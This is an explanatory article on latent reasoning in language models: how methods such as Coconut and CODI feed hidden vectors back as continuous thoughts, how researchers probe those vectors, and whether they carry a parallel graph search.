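# What continuous thought vectors encode during latent reasoning

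## How a model reasons with vectors, and how researchers read them

A large language model usually solves a hard problem more reliably if it first writes out the intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*. Writing them takes time because the model produces one word at a time, but anybody can read them. Since 2024, researchers have also trained models to take intermediate steps without words. Such a model feeds one of its own internal vectors, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, back into itself in place of the next word. The vector is a *continuous thought* (some papers say latent thought or latent token), and a model trained to produce continuous thoughts between the question and the answer is a *latent reasoning model*. Nobody can read a continuous thought directly, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it contains.

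Most of those experiments use the small models GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion). As of December 2026, no publicly documented frontier model reasons this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes nearest. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains an unconfirmed report that the model does more of its computing internally by running text through the same layers repeatedly. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes a long chain of thought before the answer.

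### From a chosen word to a fed-back vector

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an *embedding*, a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in GPT-2), and it passes the embeddings of the whole text through a stack of layers. At the last position the top layer produces another vector of the same length, the hidden state $h$. The model multiplies $h$ by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, and the softmax function turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

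$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, often the most probable one. It then looks up the token's embedding, appends it to the input, and runs the layers again.

Choosing a token discards most of the information in $h$. GPT-2 chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, so a single choice carries at most about 16 bits, while $h$ consists of 768 numbers. Later positions can still use information from earlier ones through attention, but each layer receives only what the layers below it computed. A result that first appears in a late layer can return to the first layer only through the chosen token, so an ordinary model tends to need to write out intermediate results during long calculations.

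Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, left out the pick. Their method, Coconut (from "Chain of Continuous Thought"), puts a special token after the question to open a latent mode. In that mode the model takes $h$ itself as its next input, which is possible because $h$ and an embedding have the same length, and runs the layers again to get a new $h$. One such pass is a *latent step*. After three of them the model's input is

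$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_n), h_1, h_2, h_3$$

where $e(x_1)$ to $e(x_n)$ are the embeddings of the question and the opening marker. A second special token closes the latent mode, and the model goes back to words. Hao and colleagues fixed the number of latent steps in advance.

The change also matters for training because feeding $h$ back is differentiable, so training can backpropagate the error in the final answer through every latent step that led to it. Picking a token would block this, since a tiny change in $h$ either leaves the pick the same or switches it to another token. The model doesn't use $\text{softmax}(Wh)$ in latent mode, but an observer can still compute it.

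### ProsQA and GSM8k-Aug

Two datasets recur throughout this research. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to test planning. Each problem lists facts about invented categories and asks which of two categories an entity belongs to. One example asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Three of its 23 statements are enough to answer the question: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The statements form a directed graph, with each fact as a one-way link, and the right answer is the category that a path from Tom reaches. Side branches make the task hard. Tom is also a dumpus, which leads nowhere, and every terpus is also a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus. The average problem has 23 nodes, 36 links and a shortest route of 3.8 links. Each problem comes with a *gold trace*, the reference sequence of reasoning steps, which for Tom is the three statements above.

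GSM8k-Aug contains about 385,000 grade-school arithmetic problems, most of them generated by GPT-4, with gold traces of bare equations. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem of this kind. Walt walked 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday through Wednesday. The task is to find how far he walked on Wednesday. The trace is 4 × 6 = 24, then 4 + 24 = 28, then 41 − 28 = 13.

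Arithmetic problems are useful for finding readable intermediate results, because researchers can check whether a specific number, such as 24 or 28, appears in a vector. To study parallel search, they can use ProsQA, where some nodes, such as Tom and terpus, have several outgoing links.

### Training a model to do without the words

Coconut starts from written solutions and removes them one step at a time. These are the stages for Tom's problem, with one continuous thought per written step.

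| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. |
| 1 | $h_1$, then: Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. |
| 2 | $h_1, h_2$, then: Every brimpus is a lempus. |
| 3 | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ |

ProsQA needs six such stages because its longest solutions have six steps. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues used three stages, replacing each written step with two continuous thoughts, and then added a stage that deleted any remaining reasoning text. Both schedules end with six continuous thoughts.

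At every stage, Hao and colleagues mask the training loss on the question and the thoughts, so it counts only the words that remain. In stage 1, $h_1$ lowers the loss if it helps the model write "Every terpus is a brimpus", and no term compares $h_1$ with the deleted sentence "Tom is a terpus". Hao and colleagues stress that the objective trains a thought to help predict the rest of the reasoning, not to compress the step it replaced. So if researchers find the missing step in the vector, they have found something that the training did not directly require.

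The gradual schedule was essential. A GPT-2 trained with all of its thoughts in place from the start scored 14.4 percent on GSM8k, the original set of school problems, slightly below the 16.5 percent of a GPT-2 that answers immediately. With the gradual schedule, Coconut scored 34.1 percent. Writing the steps out gave 42.9 percent.

Shen and colleagues dropped the stages. In their method, CODI, one model plays two roles on every training problem. As teacher it learns to write the solution, except for its last step, and then the answer. As student it reads the question, runs six latent steps and learns to produce the answer from them. A further term in the loss ties the two roles together. Both runs arrive at the words "The answer is:", and at the colon CODI compares the student's hidden state with the teacher's in each of the model's $M$ layers:

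$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}, \qquad L_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \text{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

The symbol sg (stop gradient) means that the teacher's state is a fixed target, so only the student's state changes to match it. By the time the teacher reaches the colon, it has attended to every written step except the last. The student must reach nearly the same state using only the question and its own six vectors.

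Shen and colleagues removed parts of CODI to see which ones mattered. Full CODI on GPT-2 scored 43.7 percent on GSM8k, close to the 44.1 percent of a model that writes its steps. The score fell to 24.5 percent without the matching term, and to 31.7 percent when the teacher's solution included the last equation, probably because the teacher could then copy that equation's result to the colon, leaving little reasoning in its state for the student to match. CODI also puts a small two-layer network and a normalization between latent steps, so the model receives a transformed copy of $h$ as its next input. Removing that network lowered the score by about one point.

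CODI's matching term acts at a single position, after the thoughts have ended, and the six thought vectors have no target of their own. Coconut's thoughts have no target either, although in the middle stages of training they have to help the model produce specific sentences. Both methods still learn from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, warn that anything readable in these models may result from that training. A model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining, with no written steps to imitate, might be much harder to read.

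### Four ways to examine a continuous thought

The method that takes the least compute is the *logit lens*, which some papers call vocabulary projection. The researcher multiplies the hidden vector by the model's output matrix and looks at which words score highest, as if the model were about to write a word. Suppose a toy model has vectors of length two and a vocabulary of three words, and let $h = (2, 1)$. Each word's score is the first number in its row of the matrix times 2, plus the second number times 1.

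| Word | Row of $W$ | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terpus | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 |
| dumpus | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.37 |
| lempus | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

In ordinary generation, the model would most likely pick "terpus", and the next pass would start from that word's embedding, which doesn't show that "dumpus" had come close. In latent mode, the vector (2, 1) itself goes into the next pass.

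The readout from a real model can be very clear. Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to CODI on Walt's problem. The top token was 24 at the opening marker, an exclamation mark at the next position, and 28 at the one after that. The numbers 24 and 28 are the two intermediate results of the gold trace, in order.

The lens can miss information in a vector. Suppose the toy vector had a third entry and the third column of $W$ held only zeros. Then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) would give identical readouts, though the next latent step might treat them quite differently. A real output matrix seldom has a direction that leaves every score unchanged, but researchers usually look at only the top five or ten tokens, and a direction that shifts thousands of scores slightly will not show up there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the lens finds only concepts that fit in one token, which is a problem for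 the invented names in ProsQA. In CODI, the lens also reads $h$ before the small network has transformed it, so the vector it reads is not quite the same as the one the next latent step uses. Researchers have tried to recover more information with trained decoders and a technique called the Jacobian lens.

A *linear probe* replaces the model's output matrix with weights that the researcher trains. The researcher collects continuous thoughts from many problems, labels each with a known quantity (such as whether a given node is reachable from Tom), and fits a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier also succeeds on problems not used for fitting, the vector contains easily accessible information about that quantity. A probe can therefore detect quantities that no word names. It can also mislead, because the vector may contain a quantity only as a by-product.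 For example, the label might correlate with a surface feature of the question that the vector also encodes, and the model may use neither.

Neither method changes the computation, so neither can show that the model depends on what the researcher found. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They argue for interventions, in which researchers change one vector, let everything after it run as usual, and see whether the answer changes.

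*Activation patching* is an intervention that copies a vector from one run of the model into another. In a second version of Walt's problem, he walks 5 miles on Monday instead of 4, so he walks 30 miles on Tuesday and 41 − 35 = 6 on Wednesday. Researchers could run the original problem but replace the thought that seems to hold 24 with the corresponding thought from the second run, which seems to hold 30. If the model takes Tuesday's distance from that vector and Monday's from the question, it should compute 41 − (4 + 30) and answer 7. Neither problem has 7 as its answer, so getting it would be strong evidence that the vector carries Tuesday's distance and that the model reads it from there. If the answer stays at 13, the model may not use the vector, or it may have a second copy of the number elsewhere.

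*Ablation* means removing part of the model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues set one continuous thought to zero, let the later steps run, and counted how often the final answer changed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five thoughts, and checked whether the model still gave the answer it gives after six. A vector of zeros is unlike any the model processed in training, so a changed answer may mean that the intervention disrupted the model's processing in general rather than removed a particular piece of information. In either experiment, an unchanged answer shows that the model could manage without the missing thoughts, but those thoughts may still have contained information.

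The benefit of latent reasoning could also come from the training schedule or the extra passes, regardless of what the vectors contain. Testing this requires a *matched control*, a model trained in the same way except for the feature under test. Hao and colleagues trained one on arithmetic with the same stages as Coconut, but with a fixed "pause" token in place of each continuous thought. It scored 24.1 percent and Coconut scored 34.1, so for GPT-2 on these problems, feeding the vectors back into the model added about ten percentage points beyond the effect of the schedule and the extra positions.

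### Decoding a step, decoding several, and searching

Papers on latent reasoning often move between three claims of rising strength, and each needs different evidence:

1. A researcher can decode a reasoning step from a continuous thought.
2. A researcher can decode several candidate next steps from the same continuous thought.
3. The model carries those candidates forward together and uses them to search.

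Walt's 24 is one example of a decoded step. To generalize from it, researchers need to test many problems and check for chance matches, since the ten most probable tokens will sometimes include the right number by accident.

Researchers in this field use the term *superposition* when several candidates can be decoded from one vector. Hao and colleagues claimed that Coconut's thoughts show superposition on ProsQA. They also claimed that the model searches, keeping several options open in its thoughts and eliminating the bad ones as it goes, much like a *breadth-first search*. A breadth-first search expands every node at one distance from the start before it moves further out, and the nodes it has just reached are its *frontier*. From Tom, the frontier is terpus and dumpus after one step, and fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus after two. After three steps it is yerpus and lempus, and the search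 has found its answer. A model that searched this way would have the first frontier in its first thought and compute the second thought by following all the links out of that frontier at once.

The toy readout above, with 0.60 on terpus and 0.37 on dumpus, could reflect either a first frontier or uncertainty about a single choice. A softmax gives every word some probability, and an ordinary language model about to write Tom's first step may well produce the same numbers. The training objective favors such predictions: if problems the model can't distinguish continue with one branch 60 percent of the time and with another 37 percent of the time, predicting 0.60 and 0.37 minimizes the loss. A ProsQA graph also has 1.6 shortest routes on average, so on some problems two first steps are both correct. Hao and colleagues based their claim on the probabilities that Coconut assigned to competing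 nodes, and they attributed ambiguous probabilities at nodes far from the end of any path to increased uncertainty.

Reading the next thought as well does not show whether the model is exploring several paths at once or choosing among them. A model that will follow only one path, but gives some probability to several first steps, will spread its probability for the second step over the continuations of each. The resulting list can look just like the second frontier of a search that follows all the paths in parallel.

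Interventions can provide better evidence. Suppose a researcher removes one candidate node's contribution from the first thought. If the model expands its candidates together, the removed node's descendants should weaken in the second thought while the others remain, and accuracy should drop on problems whose only route passes through that node. If the spread across candidates only reflected uncertainty that later steps don't use, the edit should change the readout and little else. It also helps to check first that the model needs its continuous thoughts for the task, because if it performs equally well without them, a search within them cannot explain its accuracy.

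### An older meaning of superposition

Interpretability researchers already used the word *superposition* to mean that a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions point 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values leaves only the active feature. In this older sense, most of the stored features are inactive at any given moment. In the work on continuous thoughts, superposition means that several alternatives for the same next step are active in one vector at once.

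Either can occur without the other. A thought could hold terpus and dumpus along two perpendicular directions, with no packing, and a heavily packed network could have only one feature active. But the two conflict somewhat, because packing works as long as few features are active at once, and a wide frontier needs many. If two of the three features in the plane are active at equal strength, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both can still be read, though more faintly. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel to zero and none can be read.

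## The first evidence of parallel search: Coconut on ProsQA

The claim that Coconut searches a graph in parallel comes from an experiment in which Hao and colleagues cut its latent reasoning short. They first trained GPT-2 on ProsQA through all the stages. Then, without changing the weights, they inserted the closing marker after $k$ thoughts, for every $k$ from 0 to 6, and let the model continue in words. With $k = 0$ the model should write the whole solution, and with $k = 2$ it should start at the third step.

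### How the probe works

If the model has to write after one thought, its next sentence should start with "Every", followed by the concept whose node it continues from. In Tom's problem, the candidates after one thought are his two children in the graph, terpus and dumpus, and after two thoughts they are his grandchildren. Hao and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave each candidate.

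GPT-2 has no single token for most of these names. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, show a problem in which "gerpus" takes three tokens: ger, p and us. The probability of a concept is therefore a product over its tokens. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, who later repeated the measurement, write it as

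$$p(\text{concept}) = \prod_i p(\text{tok}_i \mid \text{ctx}, \text{"Every"}, \text{tok}_{<i})$$

where ctx stands for the question and the thoughts so far. If a model gives 0.4 to "ger", 0.9 to "p" after it, and 1.0 to "us" after both, then gerpus gets 0.36. Hao and colleagues treat this number as a *value*, the model's implicit estimate of how likely the node is to lead to the right answer.

The probe only works if the model continues the solution when it is interrupted, and a standard Coconut model often doesn't. When Cui and colleagues gave Coconut fewer latent steps than it had trained with, it tended to jump straight to the answer. They suspect that the late stages of training, in which hardly any written steps remain, override what the model learned in the early ones. The code Meta released with Coconut has a setting that counters this by mixing in training data from other stages.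 The instructions set the mixing probability to 0 for the standard experiment and 0.3 for the "analysis experiment". So Hao and colleagues probably probed a different model from the one whose accuracy they report in their main results.

### Lempus after one thought, rorpus after two

The paper's worked example is a problem about Alex, whose node in the graph has four children: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. A GPT-2 trained to write out its steps ran into a dead end and then wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", a link that the problem doesn't contain. Coconut wrote a path to an irrelevant node when it used one continuous thought, but solved the problem when it used two.

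After the first thought, lempus had the highest value, 0.33. After the second, rorpus, a child of grimpus, had the highest value, 0.87. A greedy procedure would have chosen lempus first and then the best of its children. Hao and colleagues concluded that the model had kept grimpus as a candidate while lempus had a higher value, much as a breadth-first search would, and they called this pattern a fundamental mechanism behind Coconut's improvement with larger $k$.

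The two numbers do rule out one simple alternative. Suppose the model had picked one of Alex's children at random, with the probabilities read after the first thought, and then followed a link from there. Grimpus had at most 0.33. If the only way to rorpus is through grimpus, then

$$p(\text{rorpus}) = p(\text{grimpus}) \times p(\text{rorpus} \mid \text{grimpus}) \le 0.33$$

The actual value was 0.87, so between the two readouts the model must have gained better information about which branch leads to the target. It may have done so by expanding all four branches inside the vector. But the model can also attend to the question at every step, so a second pass over the same 20 or 30 statements might have been enough.

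A textbook breadth-first search doesn't rank the nodes in its frontier, so it wouldn't put 0.87 on one of them. Hao and colleagues say the values help the model drop wrong paths. That sounds more like beam search, which keeps a few promising nodes at each depth and drops the rest.

### Candidate gaps and node heights

To see whether the example was typical, Hao and colleagues ranked the candidates for each test problem and summed the values of the top one, top two and top three. For example, values of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.25 give sums of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.88. If one node has nearly all the value, all three sums are close to 1. Across the test set, there were clear gaps between the three curves after the first thought, and the gaps were smaller after the second. They read this as a shift from parallel exploration to a more focused search.

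The Coconut paper doesn't plot the same curves for a model without continuous thoughts, so the narrowing is hard to interpret. Any model that becomes more confident as it gets closer to the answer should show a similar narrowing.

Cui and colleagues did include a comparison, but on arithmetic. They retrained Coconut on GSM8k-Aug so that late training stages still included examples from earlier ones, which stopped the model from jumping to the answer. They then ran the model for one to five thoughts and sampled 100 written continuations after each number of thoughts. As a control, a text-only baseline wrote the same number of steps deterministically before sampling.

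| Steps before sampling | Distinct next steps after thoughts | Distinct next steps after written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 3.68 |
| 2 | 20.38 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 20.00 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 17.22 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 15.84 | 1.27 |

Thoughts leave far more continuations open than written steps do. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because a written step rules out its alternatives for everything that follows, while a vector may leave the choice open. Cui and colleagues point out that in a true breadth-first search, the number of options should keep growing with depth. Here it rises slightly and then falls, which they attribute to implicit pruning, though some of the fall may come from problems running out of steps. After five thoughts, the average number of distinct final answers is also 15.84, which suggests that the next thing the model wrote was usually the answer.

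The more varied samples drawn after one thought included at least one correct answer on 82.34 percent of problems, compared with 62.17 percent for the 100 samples drawn after one written step. But the most common answer was right about equally often, on 44.20 percent of problems after a thought and 44.12 percent after a written step. If the thoughts held several worked-out branches, the model was not very good at identifying the correct one.

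Hao and colleagues also examined why postponing a decision should help. They defined the *height* of a node as its shortest distance to a leaf, a node with no outgoing links. Ideally, nodes that can lead to the target would get high values and all others low ones. Across the test set, the values came closest to this ideal for nodes of low height and were more ambiguous for higher nodes. They argue that a node near the end of the graph is easier to judge because few continuations remain, so a model that waits until it reaches such nodes will choose better.

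This is plausible, but height is a poor measure of distance from the target. In Tom's problem, terpus has height 1 because one of its children, lorpus, is a leaf, but the target, lempus, is two links away. (In the drawing of Alex's graph, Hao and colleagues instead use the longest distance to a leaf, which would give terpus height 3.) The result also doesn't require parallel search. The statement "Every brimpus is a lempus" links brimpus directly to a category named in the question, so a model can recognize brimpus as a good node by matching a single statement. For a node further back, it has to chain several statements, which is harder whatever method it uses.

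### The accuracy table

Coconut's score on ProsQA appears to strongly support the search account. Coconut answered 97.0 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 77.5 percent for the GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning and 76.7 percent for the one that answered immediately. Committing to one path too early lowers accuracy on ProsQA, and Coconut supposedly avoids this.

Hao and colleagues' table also includes two variants of Coconut that keep its training schedule but feed no vectors back. One is the pause-token control, and the other puts nothing in place of the thoughts. Another row is for iCoT, an earlier method that removes the written steps token by token.

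| Method | Written steps in training | Between question and answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCoT | gradually removed | nothing | 98.2 |
| Coconut | gradually removed | continuous thoughts | 97.0 |
| Coconut, pause as thought | gradually removed | pause tokens | 96.6 |
| Coconut, without thought | gradually removed | nothing | 95.5 |
| Chain of thought | kept | written steps | 77.5 |
| No reasoning | none | nothing | 76.7 |
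| Coconut, without curriculum | none | continuous thoughts | 76.1 |
| Pause tokens only | none | pause tokens | 75.9 |

Every model trained with reasoning steps gradually removed scored above 95 percent, and every other model scored below 78 percent. Continuous thoughts made little difference in either group. The scores of Coconut and the pause-token variant differ by two problems out of 500, which is less than the variation between training runs.

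Hao and colleagues noticed that the variants did well. They suggested that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on ProsQA and pointed to GSM8k, where Coconut clearly beat both variants, as the more demanding test. This reading is sensible, but it removes most of the support that the 97.0 percent gave to the search account. If GPT-2 can solve these problems without feeding any vector back, we can't infer from accuracy whether the vectors carry a search. The variants might still search in some other way. GPT-2 has twelve layers and the longest solutions have six steps, so the model may have room to follow several paths while it reads the question.

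The low score for written reasoning is partly due to model size. Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the comparison and got similar results with GPT-2, which scored 98.0 percent with Coconut and 74.2 percent with written steps. For Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 97.6 and 95.2 percent. A larger pretrained model apparently makes far fewer of the mistakes that GPT-2 made on Alex's problem.

This matters for another of Hao and colleagues' findings. As they allowed more thoughts before the model had to write, accuracy rose, and invented links and paths to the wrong target became rarer. They took this as a sign of useful planning in the latent steps. But each added thought also removes a written sentence that GPT-2 might have got wrong. Their scoring has a similar effect, because it counts a partial path as correct if any valid path could complete it, and so can't detect an invented link in a step that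 the model never wrote. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that the result would have been different if Hao and colleagues had made the model answer at once instead of continuing the path, and later removal tests support their argument.

### From the next word back to the vector

Even setting accuracy aside, "lempus 0.33" is only indirect evidence about the first continuous thought, because the probability doesn't come from that vector alone. Before the model writes the concept after "Every", it runs all its layers again on the closing marker and on "Every", and at both positions it can attend to the whole question. The question states that Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. To spread probability over these four names, the model needs only the information that one step of the solution is missing. A pause token can convey that as well as a vector can, and Aswal and colleagues found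 the same pattern in a pause-token model.

It is also doubtful that the probability is a value, meaning an estimate of whether a node can reach the target. The probe reads off the same continuation of the gold trace that Coconut's middle training stages reward. A good prediction of that continuation and a good value often agree, but not always. Tom's problem has a detour in which every terpus is a gerpus and every gerpus is a brimpus, so gerpus leads to lempus. A good value should be high for both gerpus and brimpus. But the gold trace goes straight to brimpus, so training pushes the probability of gerpus down. The probabilities also can't add up to more than 1, so two equally good nodes can't both score above one half.

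Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) got a different result when they read the thoughts without forcing the model to write. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, they fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut's curriculum and applied the logit lens at each reasoning position, on ProsQA problems with five-step solutions. They compared the probability of the correct next node, its wrong neighbors, the final answer and all other entities. The final answer had the highest probability at every position. In a GPT-2 that wrote its steps, the correct next node had the highest probability in the early steps, and the final answer overtook it only at the last step, as expected from step-by-step reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that Coconut gets the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

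Dilgren and Wiegreffe go further and say that the top candidate in Hao and colleagues' gap analysis was in fact the final answer. That seems to confuse two readouts. Hao and colleagues measured which concept the model would write next in a path, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe made the model stop and answer. Both results can hold for the same model. A thought might mostly encode the answer, while the list of Alex's children forms only after the closing marker, when the model has to produce the next sentence of a solution. The models may also have differed, if Hao and colleagues probed one trained with mixed stages. The logit lens also has trouble with names that span several tokens, so it is an imperfect check on the other method.

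*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct method that doesn't rely on the written sentence. It measures the inner product between each continuous thought and the embedding of every node in the graph. The paper also proves that parallel search of this kind is possible.

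## A two-layer transformer that searches a graph in parallel

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues proved that continuous thoughts can carry a parallel search. They set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand and showed that each of its thoughts contains every node reached so far. They then trained a model of the same depth on ProsQA and looked for the same mechanism in it.

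### The task and the lemma

The task is ProsQA without the sentences. The input lists the graph's links and names a root and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which is reachable from the root. Each node is a single token, whereas GPT-2 splits a name like "gerpus" into three. Each link takes three tokens: its source, its target and a link marker. The input begins with a start token, followed by the links, a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the root, so a graph with $m$ links gives an input of $3m + 6$ tokens.

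The embedding of the root serves as thought 0. Let $V_c$ be the set of nodes that are reachable from the root in at most $c$ steps, let $|V_c|$ be their number, and let $u_v$ be the embedding of node $v$. The lemma at the center of the paper states that some choice of weights makes thought $c$ equal to

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

for every $c$. In words, the thought is the sum of the embeddings of all reached nodes, scaled to length one. The proof assumes that the embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are perpendicular. The inner product of $t_c$ with a node's embedding is then $1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$ if the search has reached the node, and zero if it hasn't. Anyone who knows the embeddings can read the whole set off the vector without error.

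### How two layers take one step of the search

The construction divides each vector into a content part, two buffers and a position part. A token's embedding fills only the content part, which leaves the buffers free for copies of other tokens.

Layer 1 makes those copies. It has five attention heads, each tied to one kind of marker. At that marker, the head attends a fixed number of positions back, and everywhere else it attends to the start token, which contributes nothing. At each link marker, one head copies the source from two positions back into the first buffer, and another copies the target from one position back into the second, so a link that was spread over three positions is now stored in one. Two more heads copy the candidates to the reasoning marker, and the last copies the final thought to the answer marker. Attending a fixed distance back is simple with the proof's sinusoidal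 position encodings, because a shift by a given number of positions rotates the encoding by fixed angles. The paper also gives a version for rotary encodings, another widely used kind.

Layer 2 uses a single attention head to follow every link from the reached nodes in one pass. The head's query is the content of the current thought, and its key at each link marker is the source in the first buffer. Their inner product is positive if the source is among the reached nodes and zero otherwise. A large scaling factor makes the softmax divide nearly all the attention equally among the links with a positive product. The head then takes the targets of those links from the second buffer and adds them to the thought.

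In the resulting sum, new nodes have smaller weights than old ones, nodes with several incoming links have larger weights than nodes with one, and the softmax gives a little attention to all other positions. The MLP, the small feedforward network that follows the attention in each layer, corrects this. It measures how much of each token the vector contains, replaces amounts above a small threshold with 1 and the rest with 0, and rebuilds the vector from these values. Scaling the vector to length one then gives $t_{c+1}$.

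### The construction on a graph with seven nodes

Suppose the root is r, the candidates are e and f, and the links are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d and d→e. No link leads to f.

| Thought | Nodes in the sum | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | 1 |
| 1 | r, a, b | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| 2 | r, a, b, c, d | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| 3 | r, a, b, c, d, e | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

To get from thought 1 to thought 2, the head in layer 2 attends to links whose source is r, a or b. These are r→a, r→b, a→c and b→d, and each gets a quarter of the attention. The head skips d→e because d isn't in the sum yet. Each link adds its target with weight $1/(4\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.14$, where the $\sqrt{3}$ comes from an earlier normalization. The vector now contains 0.58 of r, 0.72 of a and of b, and 0.14 of c and of d. For seven nodes the threshold is 1/28, or about 0.04, so all five nodes pass and everything else is removed. In thought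 2, the five nodes have equal weights of $1/\sqrt{5}$, because the vector has length one.

The answer marker follows thought 3. Layer 1 has copied the thought into the marker's first buffer, and layer 2 fetches e and f from the reasoning marker. The MLP turns both collections into ones and zeros and adds them up. Node e scores 2 because it is both a reached node and a candidate. Every other node scores 1, f because it is a candidate, and r, a, b, c and d because the search has reached them. The model therefore answers e. This comparison relies on the guarantee that exactly one candidate is reachable. If neither were, e and f would tie.

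Thought 3 contains every node reached so far, with r at the same weight as e, although the frontier after three steps is e alone. The paper describes its thoughts as encoding several search frontiers at once, which is accurate in that the reached set is the union of all frontiers so far. But you can't tell from a single thought when a node joined the set or by which route. Recovering the path r, b, d, e would require comparing successive thoughts and consulting the list of links. Nodes that lead to the target also get no extra weight, so the construction has nothing like the values that Hao and colleagues saw in Coconut's word probabilities.

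Because the model keeps the old nodes, cycles in the graph cause no problems, and once the set stops growing, further thoughts are all the same. The model can therefore run a fixed number of latent steps even when the distance to the answer is unknown.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $D$ be the diameter of the graph, the length of the longest shortest path between any two connected nodes. In the example, $D$ is 3. The theorem guarantees that a single set of weights gives the right answer for every graph up to a chosen size, as long as the model runs enough thoughts to cover the diameter. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps, the best result Zhu and colleagues knew of was by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. It requires $O(n^2)$ tokens for $n$ nodes, so the number of tokens grows no faster than the square of $n$.

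The saving comes from how much information one step can pass on. Specifying an arbitrary set of nodes takes one bit per node, so a thought about a ProsQA graph with 23 nodes may carry up to 23 bits, compared with about 4.5 bits for a written token that names one node.

The construction requires wide vectors because perpendicular embeddings need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and the content part and the two buffers each need that many. With GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, a vector would need more than 150,000 numbers, while GPT-2's vectors have 768. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular directions could share a smaller space, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't cover GPT-2's smooth activation function, since the proof uses a hard threshold. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist and leaves open whether training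 finds them.

### How many written steps the same problem takes

The figures of $D$ thoughts and $n^2$ tokens come from two known methods, and a more efficient way of writing out the search might need far fewer tokens. Showing that continuous thoughts are more powerful requires a proof that no written method is fast enough. Zhu and colleagues left this for future work, and other papers provide part of the answer.

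Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, had already proved that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of nodes. A written breadth-first search matches this lower bound. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it covers the worst case and a simplified transformer in which each head attends to exactly one position. Such a transformer couldn't run the two-layer construction, which needs one head to attend to many links at once. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of transformer can solve the problem with much shorter chains.

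*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves a later bound that doesn't assume hard attention. It models a transformer as a system that can move only a fixed amount of information from the earlier part of a text to the later part for each token it writes. In that model, reachability on a graph with $m$ links takes a number of tokens at least proportional to $m$. But the graphs in the proof consist of a fixed number of long, separate paths, so their diameter also grows in proportion to $m$. The number of thoughts that the construction needs grows at the same rate, so the bound doesn't show that reasoning in vectors takes fewer steps than reasoning in written tokens. The paper also shows that following a single chain of pointers for $k$ steps takes only $k$ written tokens. If every node had one outgoing link, writing would be about as fast as thinking in vectors,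 so any real advantage of vectors has to come from branching.

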